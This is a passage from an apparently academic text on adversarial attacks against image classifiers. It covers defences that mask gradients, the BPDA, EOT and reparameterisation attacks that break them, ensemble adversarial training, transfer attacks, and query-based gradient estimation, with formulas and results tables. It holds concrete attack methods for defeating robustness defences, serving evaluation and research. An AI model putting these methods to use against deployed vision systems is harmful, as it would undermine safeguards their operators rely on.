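x_adv = x′ + (ε − α) · sign(∇ₓ′ L(h(x′), y))

The first line moves each pixel up or down by α, depending on the sign of a random number drawn for that pixel. The second takes an ordinary FGSM step of size ε − α from the new point, so no pixel moves by more than ε in total. R+Step-LL works in the same way but steps towards the least likely class. The experiment used α = ε/2.

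In the one-pixel example, a random step to −0.5 lands where the gradient points left, and the second step reaches the maximum of 3.00. A random step to 0.5 leads back to the start, so the attack works half the time. In an image with many thousands of pixels, the random step only has to move far enough for the gradient to follow the broader slope, without having to guess the right direction.

On the adversarially trained Inception v3, the random step in R+Step-LL raised the white-box error from 26.6% to 64.8%, while the attack still computed only one gradient per image. This raises the lower bound on obscurity to 0.382. R+Step-LL also beat the attack with two gradient steps, which reached 58.3%, so a random direction was a better first step than the network's own gradient. On the ordinary network, the two-step attack was stronger, as expected.

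Training on R+FGSM doesn't remove the shortcut. Tramèr and colleagues trained an MNIST network on R+FGSM, and it classified over 90% of R+FGSM examples correctly but only 18.0% of examples from 20-step PGD. Ensemble adversarial training instead takes some of its gradients from models that the training cannot change.

### Shattered gradients and BPDA

The Inception network's misleading gradients came from training. Athalye and colleagues use a narrower term, obfuscated gradients, for defences whose design necessarily makes gradients useless, and they distinguish three kinds.

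A gradient is shattered when it is missing or incorrect because the defence includes an operation without a useful derivative or because the arithmetic is unstable. Thermometer encoding, for example, has no useful derivative. With ten levels, it encodes every pixel value above 0.6 and up to 0.7 as 1111110000. A small change to the pixel usually leaves the code unchanged, so the derivative is zero almost everywhere.

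Unstable arithmetic can shatter gradients even in models with no defence. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) studied classifiers that decide whether a voter has filled in a bubble on a ballot. The derivative of the cross-entropy with respect to a logit is the class's probability, minus 1 for the true class. If the model is right and rounding makes its probabilities exactly 1 and 0, all these derivatives are zero. On ResNet-20, all 1,000 bubble images had a zero gradient at PGD's first step. A much simpler linear classifier never had this problem on the same images.

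The remedy of Athalye and colleagues is backward-pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). Write the defended classifier as f(g(x)), where g is the troublesome operation. The attacker runs the real g to compute the output, but replaces it with a smooth stand-in s, chosen so that s(x) ≈ g(x), when computing the gradient. By the chain rule,

∇ₓ f(g(x)) ≈ Jₛ(x)ᵀ · ∇f(u), evaluated at u = g(x)

where Jₛ is the matrix of the stand-in's derivatives. Many defences clean up an image without changing it much, so that g(x) ≈ x. The attacker can then use s(x) = x, whose derivative matrix is the identity, and the formula becomes simpler still. The attacker cleans the image, computes the classifier's gradient there, and applies it to the uncleaned image.

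Each step is slightly wrong, so BPDA often needs more steps than an attack with exact gradients. Athalye and colleagues found that using the stand-in for the output as well made the attack many times weaker on one defence and useless on another. For thermometer encoding, they replaced each jump from 0 to 1 at level k of l with a ramp:

s(x)ₖ = min(max(x − k/l, 0), 1)

At x = 0.66 the first six ramps have a slope of 1, so the attacker has a gradient to follow. Without adversarial training, the encoded network kept 50% accuracy at ε = 0.031 under its designers' attack. BPDA reduced its accuracy to 0% at the same ε, and to 1% at about half that ε.

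A BPDA attack may fail only because its stand-in approximates the defence poorly. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) compared methods that clean images before classification. JPEG compression and blurring leave unattacked images nearly unchanged, and BPDA works fairly well against these methods with the identity function as the stand-in. Diffusion purifiers, which add noise to an image and then remove it with a generative model, substantially alter even unattacked images, and the same attack does much worse against them.

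### Stochastic gradients and EOT

A randomised defence has stochastic gradients. It transforms the image or the network differently each time, so a gradient from one run may be of little use on the next. Expectation over transformation (EOT) instead maximises the average loss over the defence's random choices t. The gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, which the attacker estimates from k samples:

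∇ₓ E_t[ L(f(t(x)), y) ] = E_t[ ∇ₓ L(f(t(x)), y) ] ≈ (1/k) Σⱼ ∇ₓ L(f(tⱼ(x)), y)

Roth and colleagues used this averaging over noise against their own detector. The attacker needs to know which random choices are possible, but not which one the defence will make.

Stochastic activation pruning switches off randomly chosen neurons. Its designers tested it only against single-step attacks. Athalye and colleagues averaged ten gradients at each step of their attack and also had to fix a division by numbers close to zero. Their attack reduced accuracy to 0% at ε = 0.031. Even when they counted an attack as successful only if the network was wrong ten times out of ten, accuracy was below 10%.

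### Vanishing or exploding gradients and reparameterisation

The third kind of obfuscated gradient occurs when a defence runs many rounds of computation and feeds each result into the next round. By the chain rule, the gradient through the whole defence is the product of the derivatives of all the rounds. If each of 50 rounds halves the gradient, the product is about 10⁻¹⁵, and if each multiplies it by 1.5, the product is over 600 million.

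Reparameterisation avoids differentiating through the defence's loop, g. The attacker looks for a differentiable function h whose outputs g leaves unchanged, so that g(h(z)) = h(z) for every z, and then searches over z instead of over images. Since f(g(h(z))) = f(h(z)), where f is the classifier, the attacker only needs to differentiate through f and h.

Defense-GAN shows both the idea and its limits. The defence has a generator G that turns a list of numbers z into a picture of a digit. A loop searches for the generated picture closest to the input, and the classifier sees only that picture. A perfect search would leave a generated picture unchanged, so Athalye and colleagues looked for adversarial examples among the generator's own outputs:

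min over z of ‖G(z) − x‖² + c · ℓ(G(z))

The first term keeps the picture close to the original, ℓ is small when the classifier is wrong, and c balances the two. The search always succeeded, with perturbations only about 1.5 times as large as an undefended classifier requires, so reparameterisation disproved the principle behind the defence. It did not break the defence itself, because the real loop is imperfect and moved these pictures slightly, after which they no longer fooled the classifier. Athalye and colleagues had to use BPDA instead, which succeeded only 45% of the time.

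### Nine defences from one conference

To find out how common obfuscated gradients were, Athalye and colleagues examined the papers accepted at the 2018 ICLR conference that argued for white-box robustness without a proof. This excluded two papers with proofs, and also the ensemble adversarial training paper, which argued only for black-box robustness. Seven of the remaining nine methods relied on obfuscated gradients:

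| Method | Kind of gradient | Attack that worked | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Shattered | BPDA | 0% |
| Input transformations (e.g. JPEG, patching from clean images) | Shattered | BPDA and EOT | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | Shattered | High-confidence examples | 5% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | Stochastic | EOT | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | Stochastic | EOT | 0% |
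| PixelDefend | Vanishing or exploding | BPDA | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | Vanishing or exploding | BPDA | 55% |

Athalye and colleagues count the first six as fully circumvented and Defense-GAN as partly circumvented. "Fully" slightly overstates the result for PixelDefend, which kept 9% accuracy, though this is far below the 46% its designers had reported. The figures are for each method alone, and some methods keep more accuracy when combined with adversarial training.

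Local intrinsic dimensionality is a statistic for detecting adversarial examples. Its proposers, who told Athalye and colleagues that they did not intend it as a defence, had tried to evade it with gradients and failed completely. The statistic depends on an image's nearest neighbours among other images, and these change as the image moves, so following the gradient towards the current neighbours does not help the attacker evade detection. Athalye and colleagues ignored the detector and made examples that the classifier got wrong with high confidence. The detector accepted 97% of them as normal, compared with 98% of untouched images.

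The two methods without obfuscated gradients were both forms of adversarial training, and Athalye and colleagues could not refute the claims of either paper. One of the methods, PGD training, kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.031.

### Five warning signs

An evaluator can often notice masked gradients without knowing their cause. Athalye and colleagues list five signs.

1. One-step attacks do better than iterative ones. An iterative attack can recompute the gradient and correct its course, so if it does worse it has probably got stuck at a local maximum of the loss.
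2. Black-box attacks do better than white-box ones. A white-box attacker can do anything that a black-box attacker can. With thermometer encoding and adversarial training, transferred examples left 67% accuracy while the designers' white-box attack left 80%.
3. An attack with no limit on the perturbation succeeds less than 100% of the time. Such an attacker could simply replace the image with a picture of something else. The designers of Defense-GAN had run an unlimited attack that caused errors on only 30% of images for the weakest model and under 5% for the strongest.
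4. Random sampling finds adversarial examples where gradients find none. If 100,000 or more random points within the budget include a success, a search that uses the slope of the loss should have found one too.
5. A larger perturbation budget does not raise the success rate. Every perturbation allowed under a small budget is also allowed under a larger one, so the best possible attack can never do worse, and it should normally do much better.

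Each sign reveals a fault in the attack, but not how accurate the model would be under a better one. The absence of all five proves even less, because all the attacks compared may be weak for the same reason. An unlimited attack can also succeed every time because large changes carry it past the small bumps that stop it within the real budget. Athalye and colleagues warn that the signs may not cover every case.

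"Ensemble everything everywhere", a defence from 2024, classifies noisy copies of an image at several resolutions and combines predictions from several layers of the network through an operation called CrossMax. Two results looked reassuring. An unlimited attack that started from a blank image produced recognisable features of the target class, which suggested that the gradients were meaningful. Under AutoAttack, the standard set of attacks from Croce and Hein, the defence still classified 61.8% of CIFAR-10 images correctly at ε = 8/255.

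Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, found severe gradient masking. PGD with 500 steps reduced accuracy to 54.0%. They then computed the perturbations on a copy that used a plain average instead of CrossMax and applied them to the real defence, which reduced accuracy to 32.6%. Adding EOT lowered it to 27.5%, and using more steps, more random samples and a different loss lowered it to 11.3%. These figures come from only 100 images, but the drop is far too large to be due to chance.

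An existing test would have exposed the problem. It retrains the model's last layer so that every image is certain to have an adversarial example nearby, then checks whether the attack finds it. The original attack passed only 60% of the time. Attacks can also be faulty. The first version of Zhang and colleagues' report overstated how badly the attack broke the defence, because a bug let perturbations exceed the budget.

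Checks for masking have since become routine in defence papers. For example, *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) runs PGD with 1 to 200 steps and with budgets from 2/255 to 64/255, and finds that accuracy falls as the attack gets stronger. It also reports results for each of AutoAttack's four components separately. These checks rule out some obvious failures, but they all use standard attacks, and "Ensemble everything everywhere" had also done well against AutoAttack.

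### Masked gradients in 2025 and 2026

New defences still mask gradients. In April 2025, Räber, Plesner and colleagues (2025), in *Human Aligned Compression for Robust Models*, reported that compressing and restoring an image several times in a row made compression a significantly better defence. In August, the same four researchers withdrew much of that claim. Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *Keep It Real*, attacked a defence that applies JPEG compression 50 times, using PGD at ε = 8/255 on ImageNet. They varied how many rounds of compression the attacker included when computing the gradient:

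| Rounds in the attacker's gradient | Accuracy of the 50-round defence |
|---|---|
| 50 | 67.9% |
| 25 | 65.7% |
| 10 | 58.8% |
| 5 | 43.6% |
| 1 | 7.1% |

The defence's accuracy without any attack was 69.9%, and an attack that differentiated through all 50 rounds of compression barely reduced it. Differentiating through only one round almost completely broke the defence. A defence that compresses the image only once kept 5.5% accuracy under attack, so the other 49 rounds added less than two percentage points of real robustness.

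*Keep It Real* also describes a clear example of the warning signs. With Hyperprior, a learned compression model, accuracy was 78.7% both without an attack and under white-box PGD. PGD computed on the bare classifier reduced it to 27.2%, and BPDA with a trained stand-in reduced it to 0.02%. Räber and colleagues then replaced Hyperprior's gradient with random noise, and the white-box attack did no worse.

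They argue that another group of compression models, which fill in realistic detail, is harder to attack for reasons other than masking. The evidence for this is mixed. Their main comparison uses PGD with 10 steps, which left one such model, CRDR, with 24.4% accuracy at ε = 8/255 in a test on 5,000 images. With 400 steps, its accuracy was 6.5%, compared with 1.5% for the same model's less realistic setting. Realism therefore helped, but much less than it appeared to with 10 steps.

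Errors in the attacker's code can have the same effect as a masked gradient. Kassis, Hengartner and Yu found such errors in earlier attacks on diffusion purifiers (*DiffBreak*, 2024, revised February 2026). Because of rounding, some code probably evaluated the generative model at slightly different time steps when computing the output and the gradient. Other code averaged too few random samples. When they corrected the gradients but kept the old test, which purifies each finished adversarial example once, the accuracy of the purifier DiffPure fell from 62.1% to 48.1%.

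The error mattered most for MimicDiffusion, which generates a new image from pure noise and uses the input only to guide the process. The guidance is a gradient, so an attacker needs second derivatives, which the usual software does not compute by default. The original evaluation therefore attacked the defence without a meaningful gradient and reported 92.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10. With correct gradients, accuracy was 25.8% when the classifier took a majority vote over 128 purified copies. It was 2.7% when a single wrong answer among the 128 counted as a successful attack, but this standard is much stricter and accounts for part of the drop from 92.7%.

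The same mistake occurs outside image classification. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) studies defences meant to stop attackers from reconstructing a model's training data. It finds that the attacks recover substantially more of the data after simple adaptive changes, and warns against "calling an optimization failure 'privacy'". *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of robustness testing, describes work on gradient masking as still evolving and says that no single procedure covers deterministic defences, randomised defences, multimodal models and AI agents.

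## Ensemble adversarial training and tests with transferred examples

Ensemble adversarial training takes most of its adversarial examples from networks other than the one being trained. The networks that Tramèr and colleagues trained this way in 2017 did well against that year's transfer attacks but badly against later ones.

### Taking examples from fixed networks

The trainer starts with one or more networks that someone has already trained and whose parameters will not change. Each training step then goes as follows:

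1. Pick a source s at random from the network in training, h, and the fixed networks f₁, …, fₙ₋₁.
2. Replace half of the images in the batch with Step-LL examples computed on s, which move each image towards the class that s considers least likely.
3. Update h on the mixed batch, using the correct labels.

When the source is a fixed network f, the loss on a perturbed image is

L(h(x_adv), y), where x_adv = x − ε · sign(∇ₓ L(f(x), y_LL))

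Here h is used only to classify the examples, not to generate them. No change to h's parameters can make these examples weaker, so training can lower the loss on them only by making h classify them correctly. When the source is h itself, training can still lower the loss by making h's gradient misleading, but only on those batches.

Tramèr and colleagues trained three such networks on ImageNet:

| Label | Network trained | Fixed networks |
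|---|---|---|
| v3-ens3 | Inception v3 | Inception v3, ResNet v2 (50 layers) |
| v3-ens4 | Inception v3 | Inception v3, ResNet v2 (50 layers), Inception ResNet v2 |
| IRv2-ens | Inception ResNet v2 | Inception v3, Inception ResNet v2 |

The number in each label counts all the sources, including the network being trained. Each training run produces a single network, and the other networks are used only during training.

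The method can take less computation per batch than ordinary adversarial training. A fixed network's gradient at a given image never changes, so the trainer can compute it once and store it. With three sources, only about one batch in three needs a fresh gradient for the attack. Tramèr and colleagues did not store the gradients, and had to use smaller batches to fit all the networks into memory. Training also took longer to converge. The Inception v3 networks needed 280 passes through the training set, compared with 187 for the ordinary adversarially trained version.

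### A bound with a demanding condition

Tramèr and colleagues support the method with a theorem from domain adaptation, the study of models that learn from some sources of data and then face another. Let 𝒜₁, …, 𝒜ₖ be the distributions of adversarial examples from the k fixed networks, and 𝒜* the distribution from a future attacker. The training set has N examples, N/k from each fixed network. (The theorem ignores clean images and examples computed on h.) Write R̂(h) for the average loss on the training set and R(h, 𝒜*) for the expected loss against the future attacker. With probability at least 1 − δ, every network h in the class 𝓗 satisfies

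|R̂(h) − R(h, 𝒜*)| ≤ disc + 2·Rad_N(𝓗) + O(√(ln(1/δ)/N))

Rad_N is the Rademacher complexity, which measures how easily networks in 𝓗 can fit random labels. It shrinks towards zero as N grows, and so does the last term. The discrepancy, disc, does not depend on N:

disc = (1/k) Σᵢ sup over h₁, h₂ in 𝓗 of | P(h₁ and h₂ agree on 𝒜ᵢ) − P(h₁ and h₂ agree on 𝒜*) |

For each training source, the discrepancy measures the largest change in how often any two networks agree when that source's examples are replaced with the future attacker's. If two networks agree on 90% of the examples from every training source but on only 20% of the attacker's, the discrepancy is at least 0.7.

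The bound means that a network that handles its training attacks well will also handle a future attack, provided the future attack is not "much stronger" on average. But this condition excludes the attackers that a defender worries about. Suppose that h misclassifies 10% of its training examples and 78% of a new attacker's. The left side of the bound is 0.68, so with plenty of training data the discrepancy must be close to 0.68 or higher. The theorem still holds, but it gives no protection against this attack. Nobody can calculate the discrepancy for an attack that does not exist yet, and even for a known attack, the calculation requires an impractical search over all pairs of large networks.

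The formal condition also depends on how different an attack is, not how strong it is, so a weak but unusual attack can violate it. The theorem allows 𝒜* to come from an attacker who uses h's own gradients or scores, but such an attacker picks examples on which h in particular fails, which makes a large discrepancy likely. Tramèr and colleagues say they would have preferred a guarantee against arbitrary attackers, but they considered one not achievable for ImageNet at the time and relied on experiments.

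### Twenty transferred attacks

For the test, they held out three networks that had supplied no training examples: Inception v4, a 50-layer ResNet v1 and a 101-layer ResNet v2. They ran five attacks (Step-LL, R+Step-LL, FGSM, iterative FGSM and PGD with a margin loss) on each of these, and on all three combined. This gave 20 sets of adversarial examples for 10,000 ImageNet images, with ε = 16/256. For each target, they reported the highest error rate that any one of the 20 attacks achieved:

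| Network | Clean error | White-box Step-LL | Worst transferred attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3, ordinary training | 22.0% | 69.6% | 51.2% |
| Inception v3, adversarial training | 22.0% | 26.6% | 40.8% |
| v3-ens3 | 23.6% | 30.0% | 34.0% |
| v3-ens4 | 24.2% | 43.3% | 33.4% |
| Inception ResNet v2, ordinary training | 19.6% | 50.7% | 44.4% |
| Inception ResNet v2, adversarial training | 19.8% | 21.4% | 34.5% |
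| IRv2-ens | 20.2% | 26.0% | 27.0% |

Compared with ordinary adversarial training, ensemble adversarial training reduced the worst error on transferred examples from 40.8% to 33.4% for Inception v3 and from 34.5% to 27.0% for Inception ResNet v2. It slightly increased the error on clean images.

Adding a fourth source in v3-ens4 gave an advantage of only 0.6 points over v3-ens3, which is within sampling error for 10,000 images. Error under white-box Step-LL rose by 13.3 points, because v3-ens4 had trained on fewer of its own adversarial examples. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that the benefit comes mainly from separating the attack from the network being trained, and much less from the variety of examples. The method was less reliable on MNIST. For one fully connected network, the worst transferred error rose from 32.5% to 38.6% when training used a single fixed network, but fell to 29.8%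 with three.

The new networks also had less gradient masking. A single-step attack achieved 13% of the loss that an iterative attack could reach on v3-ens3 and 18% on v3-ens4, compared with 7% after ordinary adversarial training. Two gradient steps were again a stronger attack than a random step followed by one gradient step, as expected when the gradient is informative.

Ensemble adversarial training improved the network's gradients but did not make it robust to attackers who can use them. Tramèr and colleagues report that white-box iterative attacks and R+Step-LL caused about as many errors as they had on the ordinary adversarially trained network. Their case for the defence therefore rests on its performance against attackers who cannot see the parameters. They did not test attackers who query the target and read its scores, but they named them as a threat.

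Even as a test of transfer, the 20 attacks were weak. By the same measure, the undefended Inception ResNet v2 would have a robust accuracy of 55.6%, although an iterative white-box attack fools it on nearly every image. The FGSM attacks were the most effective of the 20, and attacking all three held-out networks together was no more effective than attacking them separately.

The main test also left out an attack that its threat model allows, in which the attacker trains another network with the same defence and uses it as a surrogate. All three held-out networks were undefended. Tramèr and colleagues did try one defended surrogate, and found that examples computed on v3-ens4 did not transfer well to v3-ens3.

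### The NIPS 2017 competition

A larger test with independent attackers followed within months. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018) describes a contest that Google Brain organised for the NIPS 2017 conference. Teams submitted programs that either produced adversarial images or classified them. Attack programs could not query the defences, and had 500 seconds for each batch of 100 images. The organisers drew ε for each batch from 4/255, 8/255, 12/255 and 16/255, ran every attack, and tested every defence on the resulting images. A defence's score was its average accuracy over all attacks and images.

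In the first development round, IRv2-ens came first of 70 entries with 95.3%, ahead of 89.9% for the runner-up. The images were deliberately easy, and the network's accuracy without any attack was 97.9%. Tramèr and colleagues then released its parameters, and it served as a baseline in the final, which used 5,000 secret images. After the contest, the organisers also calculated each defence's accuracy against the single attack that hurt it most:

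| Final rank | Defence | Average accuracy | Accuracy under worst attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Network that removes adversarial noise | 95.3% | 11.8% |
| 2 | Random resizing and padding before IRv2-ens | 92.4% | 25.2% |
| 24 | Random changes to the image before IRv2-ens | 87.2% | 53.6% |
| 56 | IRv2-ens alone | 77.3% | 1.9% |

The winner's average happens to equal IRv2-ens's first-round average, but one attack in the final fooled the winner on 88% of images. An average over many attacks can hide such a failure. Judging by the published scores, 145 attacks counted towards the final, so an attack that succeeds on every image lowers a defence's average by only 0.7 points. Many of the 145 were targeted attacks, which Kurakin and colleagues describe as much weaker. The average is a fair estimate of a defence's accuracy against a randomly chosen entrant, but a real attacker would choose the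 attack that works best.

Entrants could by then compute gradients on the released IRv2-ens network, so the 1.9% for that network alone is not a transfer result. The winning attack used gradients from IRv2-ens and seven other networks combined. Tramèr and colleagues point out that the defence with the best worst-case result, 53.6%, was built on IRv2-ens. That result may be due more to the secrecy of the random changes than to the network, since no entrant could design an attack for the two together. Athalye and colleagues attacked random resizing and padding, the second-placed team's method, only later.

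### Better transfer attacks on the same networks

The same team won the defence track and both attack tracks. In *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017) compare their attack to training a model, with the surrogates as training data and the unseen target as test data. FGSM underfits because one large step is too crude to fool even the surrogate reliably. Iterative FGSM overfits because it reaches peaks in the loss that are specific to the surrogate. Its success on other networks fell as the team increased the number of steps.

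Their remedy is to accumulate gradients from one step to the next:

gᵗ⁺¹ = μ · gᵗ + ∇ₓL(xᵗ, y) / ‖∇ₓL(xᵗ, y)‖₁

xᵗ⁺¹ = xᵗ + α · sign(gᵗ⁺¹)

The division puts all gradients on the same scale, and μ, usually 1, sets how much of the previous running total to keep. If a pixel's scaled gradients in three successive steps are 3, −1 and 2, the ordinary attack moves the pixel up, down and up again. With μ = 1 the running totals are 3, 2 and 4, so the pixel moves up every time and the small dip in the second step doesn't divert the attack.

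Dong and colleagues also attacked several surrogates at once, reasoning that a perturbation that fools all of them is more likely to fool another network. They attacked a weighted average of the surrogates' logits as if it came from one network. With momentum and three surrogates, this attack fooled an undefended Inception v3 on 87.9% of images, compared with 83.3% when they averaged probabilities and 81.9% when they averaged losses.

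Input diversity, a later method, randomly resizes and pads the image before each gradient computation, so that the perturbation does not depend on the exact position of every pixel. Dong, Pang and colleagues (2019), in *Evading Defenses to Transferable Adversarial Examples by Translation-Invariant Attacks*, went further in this direction. They had noticed that defended networks base their answers on different regions of the image from ordinary networks. A perturbation concentrated on the surrogate's favourite regions may therefore miss what matters to the target. So they looked for a perturbation that works on many slightly shifted copies of the image:

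maximise Σᵢⱼ wᵢⱼ · L(Tᵢⱼ(x′), y)

Here Tᵢⱼ shifts the image by i pixels in one direction and j in the other, and the weights wᵢⱼ are smaller for larger shifts. With shifts of up to 7 pixels each way there are 15 × 15 = 225 copies, each of which would need its own gradient. But image classifiers respond almost identically to an image and a slightly shifted copy, so the gradient at the original can stand in for all the others. Shifting this one gradient back by each amount and adding up the results is the same as blurring it with the matrix of weights W:

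∇ ≈ W ∗ ∇ₓL(x′, y)

The attack therefore takes about as much computation as before. The table shows how often these methods made the three networks from 2017 misclassify inputs, always with ε = 16/255.

| Attack | Surrogates | v3-ens3 | v3-ens4 | IRv2-ens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | Inception ResNet v2 | 13.1% | 12.1% | 7.5% |
| Iterative FGSM | Inception ResNet v2 | 8.9% | 7.8% | 5.8% |
| Momentum | Inception ResNet v2 | 26.1% | 20.9% | 15.7% |
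| Momentum | Six, including two defended | 37.6% | 40.3% | 23.3% |
| Momentum (2019 test) | Four undefended | 50.5% | 48.3% | 32.8% |
| Input diversity | Four undefended | 66.0% | 63.3% | 45.9% |
| Input diversity and translation invariance | Four undefended | 84.8% | 82.7% | 78.0% |

The first four rows come from the 2017 paper and the rest from the 2019 paper. Comparisons within each group are sound, but the two papers used different images, so the jump between the groups does not prove that defended surrogates hinder the attack. The last row is the most damaging result because the attacker used only ordinary networks and did not account for how the targets had been trained.

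These percentages are also not directly comparable with the original error rates. Tramèr and colleagues counted every wrong answer, including those on images the network gets wrong without an attack. The 2017 momentum paper used only images that all the networks classify correctly. If IRv2-ens makes errors on 20.2% of clean images and 27.0% of attacked ones, the attack has spoiled roughly 8.5% of the correct answers. That is close to the 7.5% for FGSM in the table, so the two papers report similar initial results for the defence.

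Wu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Skip Connections Matter*, changed how the attacker computes the surrogate's gradient. Many networks consist of blocks that add a correction f(z) to their input z. By the chain rule, each block multiplies the gradient by 1 + f′(z), where the 1 comes from the direct connection that skips the correction. Wu and colleagues used 1 + γ·f′(z) instead, with γ = 0.2 for one family of surrogates. This makes the gradient inaccurate for the surrogate but more reliant on simple image features that many networks share. With three surrogates and translation invariance, the attack fooled v3-ens3 on 87.7% of images, v3-ens4 on 85.1% and IRv2-ens on 77.8%. None of the surrogates shared the targets' Inception architecture.

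In April 2020, Tramèr and colleagues added a note on these attacks to their own paper. They wrote that the best attack to date, by Wu and colleagues, reduced the accuracy of IRv2-ens to 22%, but maintained that ensemble adversarial training still helps. The figures give this some support. The best three-surrogate attack that Wu and colleagues report against an undefended Inception ResNet v2 succeeded on 88.3% of images, compared with 78% for IRv2-ens, but this ten-point advantage is much smaller than the original results suggested. Tramèr and colleagues also wrote that adversarial training with multi-step attacks by then worked on ImageNet and had superseded their method. They cited work by Wong, Rice and Kolter in which single-step training with a random start, suitably tuned and stopped early, gave white-box robustness comparable to that of multi-step training.

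### Results since 2022

Later attacks left these networks with very little robustness to transferred examples. *Boosting the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks with Global Momentum Initialization* (2022) used four surrogates and reports success rates of 98.0%, 97.2% and 95.0% on what appear to be the same three targets. The paper's headline average of 98.6% includes attacks on the surrogates themselves, and the average over the three targets alone is 96.7%.

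*Boosting Adversarial Transferability Against Defenses via Multi-Scale Transformation* (2025) reports attack success rates of 89.5% on v3-ens3, 90.0% on v3-ens4 and 82.5% on IRv2-ens. These rates are lower than those from 2022, but the attacker used only two surrogates, Inception v3 and Inception v4. Adding the new transformation to an existing combination of methods raised success by 9.5 to 13.2 percentage points. The same attack succeeded on 85.1% of images against the denoising defence that won the 2017 competition.

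Researchers still use the three networks as standard targets. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Ensemble Non-Attention* (2025) lists them as "defense models", along with two ordinary networks, Inception v4 and Inception ResNet v2. A high success rate against such a group is weak evidence that an attack would work on a modern defence. *RobustBlack* (2024) makes this criticism of black-box research in general. It tests 13 popular attacks on more robust networks and concludes that earlier findings about which attacks transfer well do not hold for those networks.

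*Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026), a review and benchmark, warns that comparisons between categories of transfer attack can mislead, since an attacker can combine them. It confirms that attacks work better with several surrogate models than with one, and that fine-tuning the surrogates helps further. It also recommends that researchers report how much computation their attacks use, and notes that real attackers often have to save their images as files, which restricts the pixel values they can use.

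### What a failed transfer attack shows

If a transferred example fools the target, the target is vulnerable at that image. A failure is harder to interpret, because the attack may not have fooled even the surrogate, or it may have exploited a peculiarity of the surrogate. Both possibilities must be ruled out before the failure counts as evidence that the target resists something to which most networks are vulnerable.

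An evaluator can check how often the transferred examples fool the surrogate they were computed on. In the 2017 experiments of Dong and colleagues, FGSM examples computed on Inception v3 fooled that network on only 72.3% of images, so over a quarter of the transferred examples had already failed on the surrogate. Iterative FGSM fooled Inception v3 every time, but its examples fooled an undefended Inception v4 on only 22.8% of images and v3-ens3 on 7.5%. Since more than three quarters of them failed on a network with no defence, their failure on v3-ens3 is mostly due to the surrogate and the attack.

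An undefended network that was not used to create the attack is therefore a useful control. The momentum attack with several surrogates does much better on this check. It succeeded 87.9% of the time against an undefended Inception v3 and 37.6% of the time against v3-ens3, though the surrogates differed between the two cases. A gap this large is reasonable evidence that the defence resisted that kind of perturbation, but poor evidence about other kinds, as translation-invariant attacks showed two years later.

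The choice of surrogate can change the result of the same attack. Wu and colleagues ran PGD on a 152-layer ResNet and fooled IRv2-ens on 7.0% of images. The rate was 10.4% with a 201-layer DenseNet as the surrogate, and 23.5% with both of these and a smaller ResNet. The DenseNet was the better single surrogate for PGD, but the ResNet was better once they added translation invariance, so an evaluator can't assume that one surrogate will suit every attack.

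In the original test of IRv2-ens, the worst of the 20 attacks caused errors on 27.0% of images, while the 2020 attack caused errors on about 78%. The network's obscurity to the original test was therefore at least about 0.51, though the two figures come from different sets of images. Its makers trained it carefully and reported it honestly, and it was more robust than its predecessors to the attacks they tried. But a low transfer rate limits only what an attacker can achieve with those surrogates and methods. It gives no assurance against an attacker who can query the target and adjust the perturbation according to its outputs.

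## Finding adversarial examples from output scores

An attacker who can query the target for output scores doesn't need a surrogate. The attacker can estimate the gradient by comparing the scores of slightly different images, then use this estimate in FGSM or PGD in place of the true gradient, which a white-box attacker would calculate from the parameters.

### Finite differences

Let g(x) be the quantity the attacker wants to raise, such as the negative of the margin loss, and let eᵢ be an image that is 1 at pixel i and 0 everywhere else. The two-sided finite difference estimates the slope at that pixel from two queries:

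ĝᵢ = [ g(x + δeᵢ) − g(x − δeᵢ) ] / 2δ

For example, suppose g is −1.997 when the attacker brightens a pixel by δ = 0.01 and −2.005 when the attacker darkens it by the same amount. The estimate is 0.008/0.02 = 0.4, so brightening this pixel helps the attack.

A one-sided difference, [g(x + δeᵢ) − g(x)]/δ, saves almost half the queries because every pixel can share the query at x. It is less accurate, as a Taylor expansion along pixel i shows:

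g(x ± δeᵢ) = g(x) ± δg′ + (δ²/2)g″ ± (δ³/6)g‴ + …

Subtracting one version from the other cancels the curvature term g″, leaving an error of about δ²g‴/6. The one-sided difference has an error of about δg″/2, which is usually much larger. But high accuracy is often unnecessary. As Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017) point out in *ZOO*, FGSM uses only the sign of each slope.

### From probabilities back to logits

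Many services return only probabilities, but these are enough to recover the logit margin, as in the earlier example of the cat picture. The logarithm of the softmax formula shows why:

log pᵢ = zᵢ − C(x), where C(x) = log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The term C(x) is the same for every class. It changes from one image to the next, so the attacker can't tell how a single logit changed between two queries. But it cancels when the attacker subtracts one class from another:

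log p_y − log p_k = (z_y − C(x)) − (z_k − C(x)) = z_y − z_k

Here y is the true class and k is the most likely wrong class. The logarithm preserves order, so k also has the highest logit among the wrong classes, and the right-hand side equals the margin loss. *Practical Black-box Attacks on Deep Neural Networks using Efficient Query Mechanisms* (Bhagoji, He and colleagues, 2018) notes that an untargeted attack needs the probabilities of only the two most likely classes.

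### Why the margin works better on a confident model

The cross-entropy is almost flat when a model is very confident. With two classes and a margin of 20, for example, a change to the image that lowers the margin by 0.01 raises the cross-entropy by only 2 × 10⁻¹¹.

In exact arithmetic, this would not matter to an attack that uses only signs. But a model usually computes with 32-bit numbers, which are about 6 × 10⁻⁸ apart just below 1, so it returns p_y = 1 both before and after the change, and the estimated slope is zero. The runner-up's probability is about 2 × 10⁻⁹, and 32-bit numbers that small are much closer together, so its 1% rise is still visible. The logarithm turns this rise into a change of 0.01 in the margin. A service that rounds its scores can remove this signal, because the runner-up's probability is so small.

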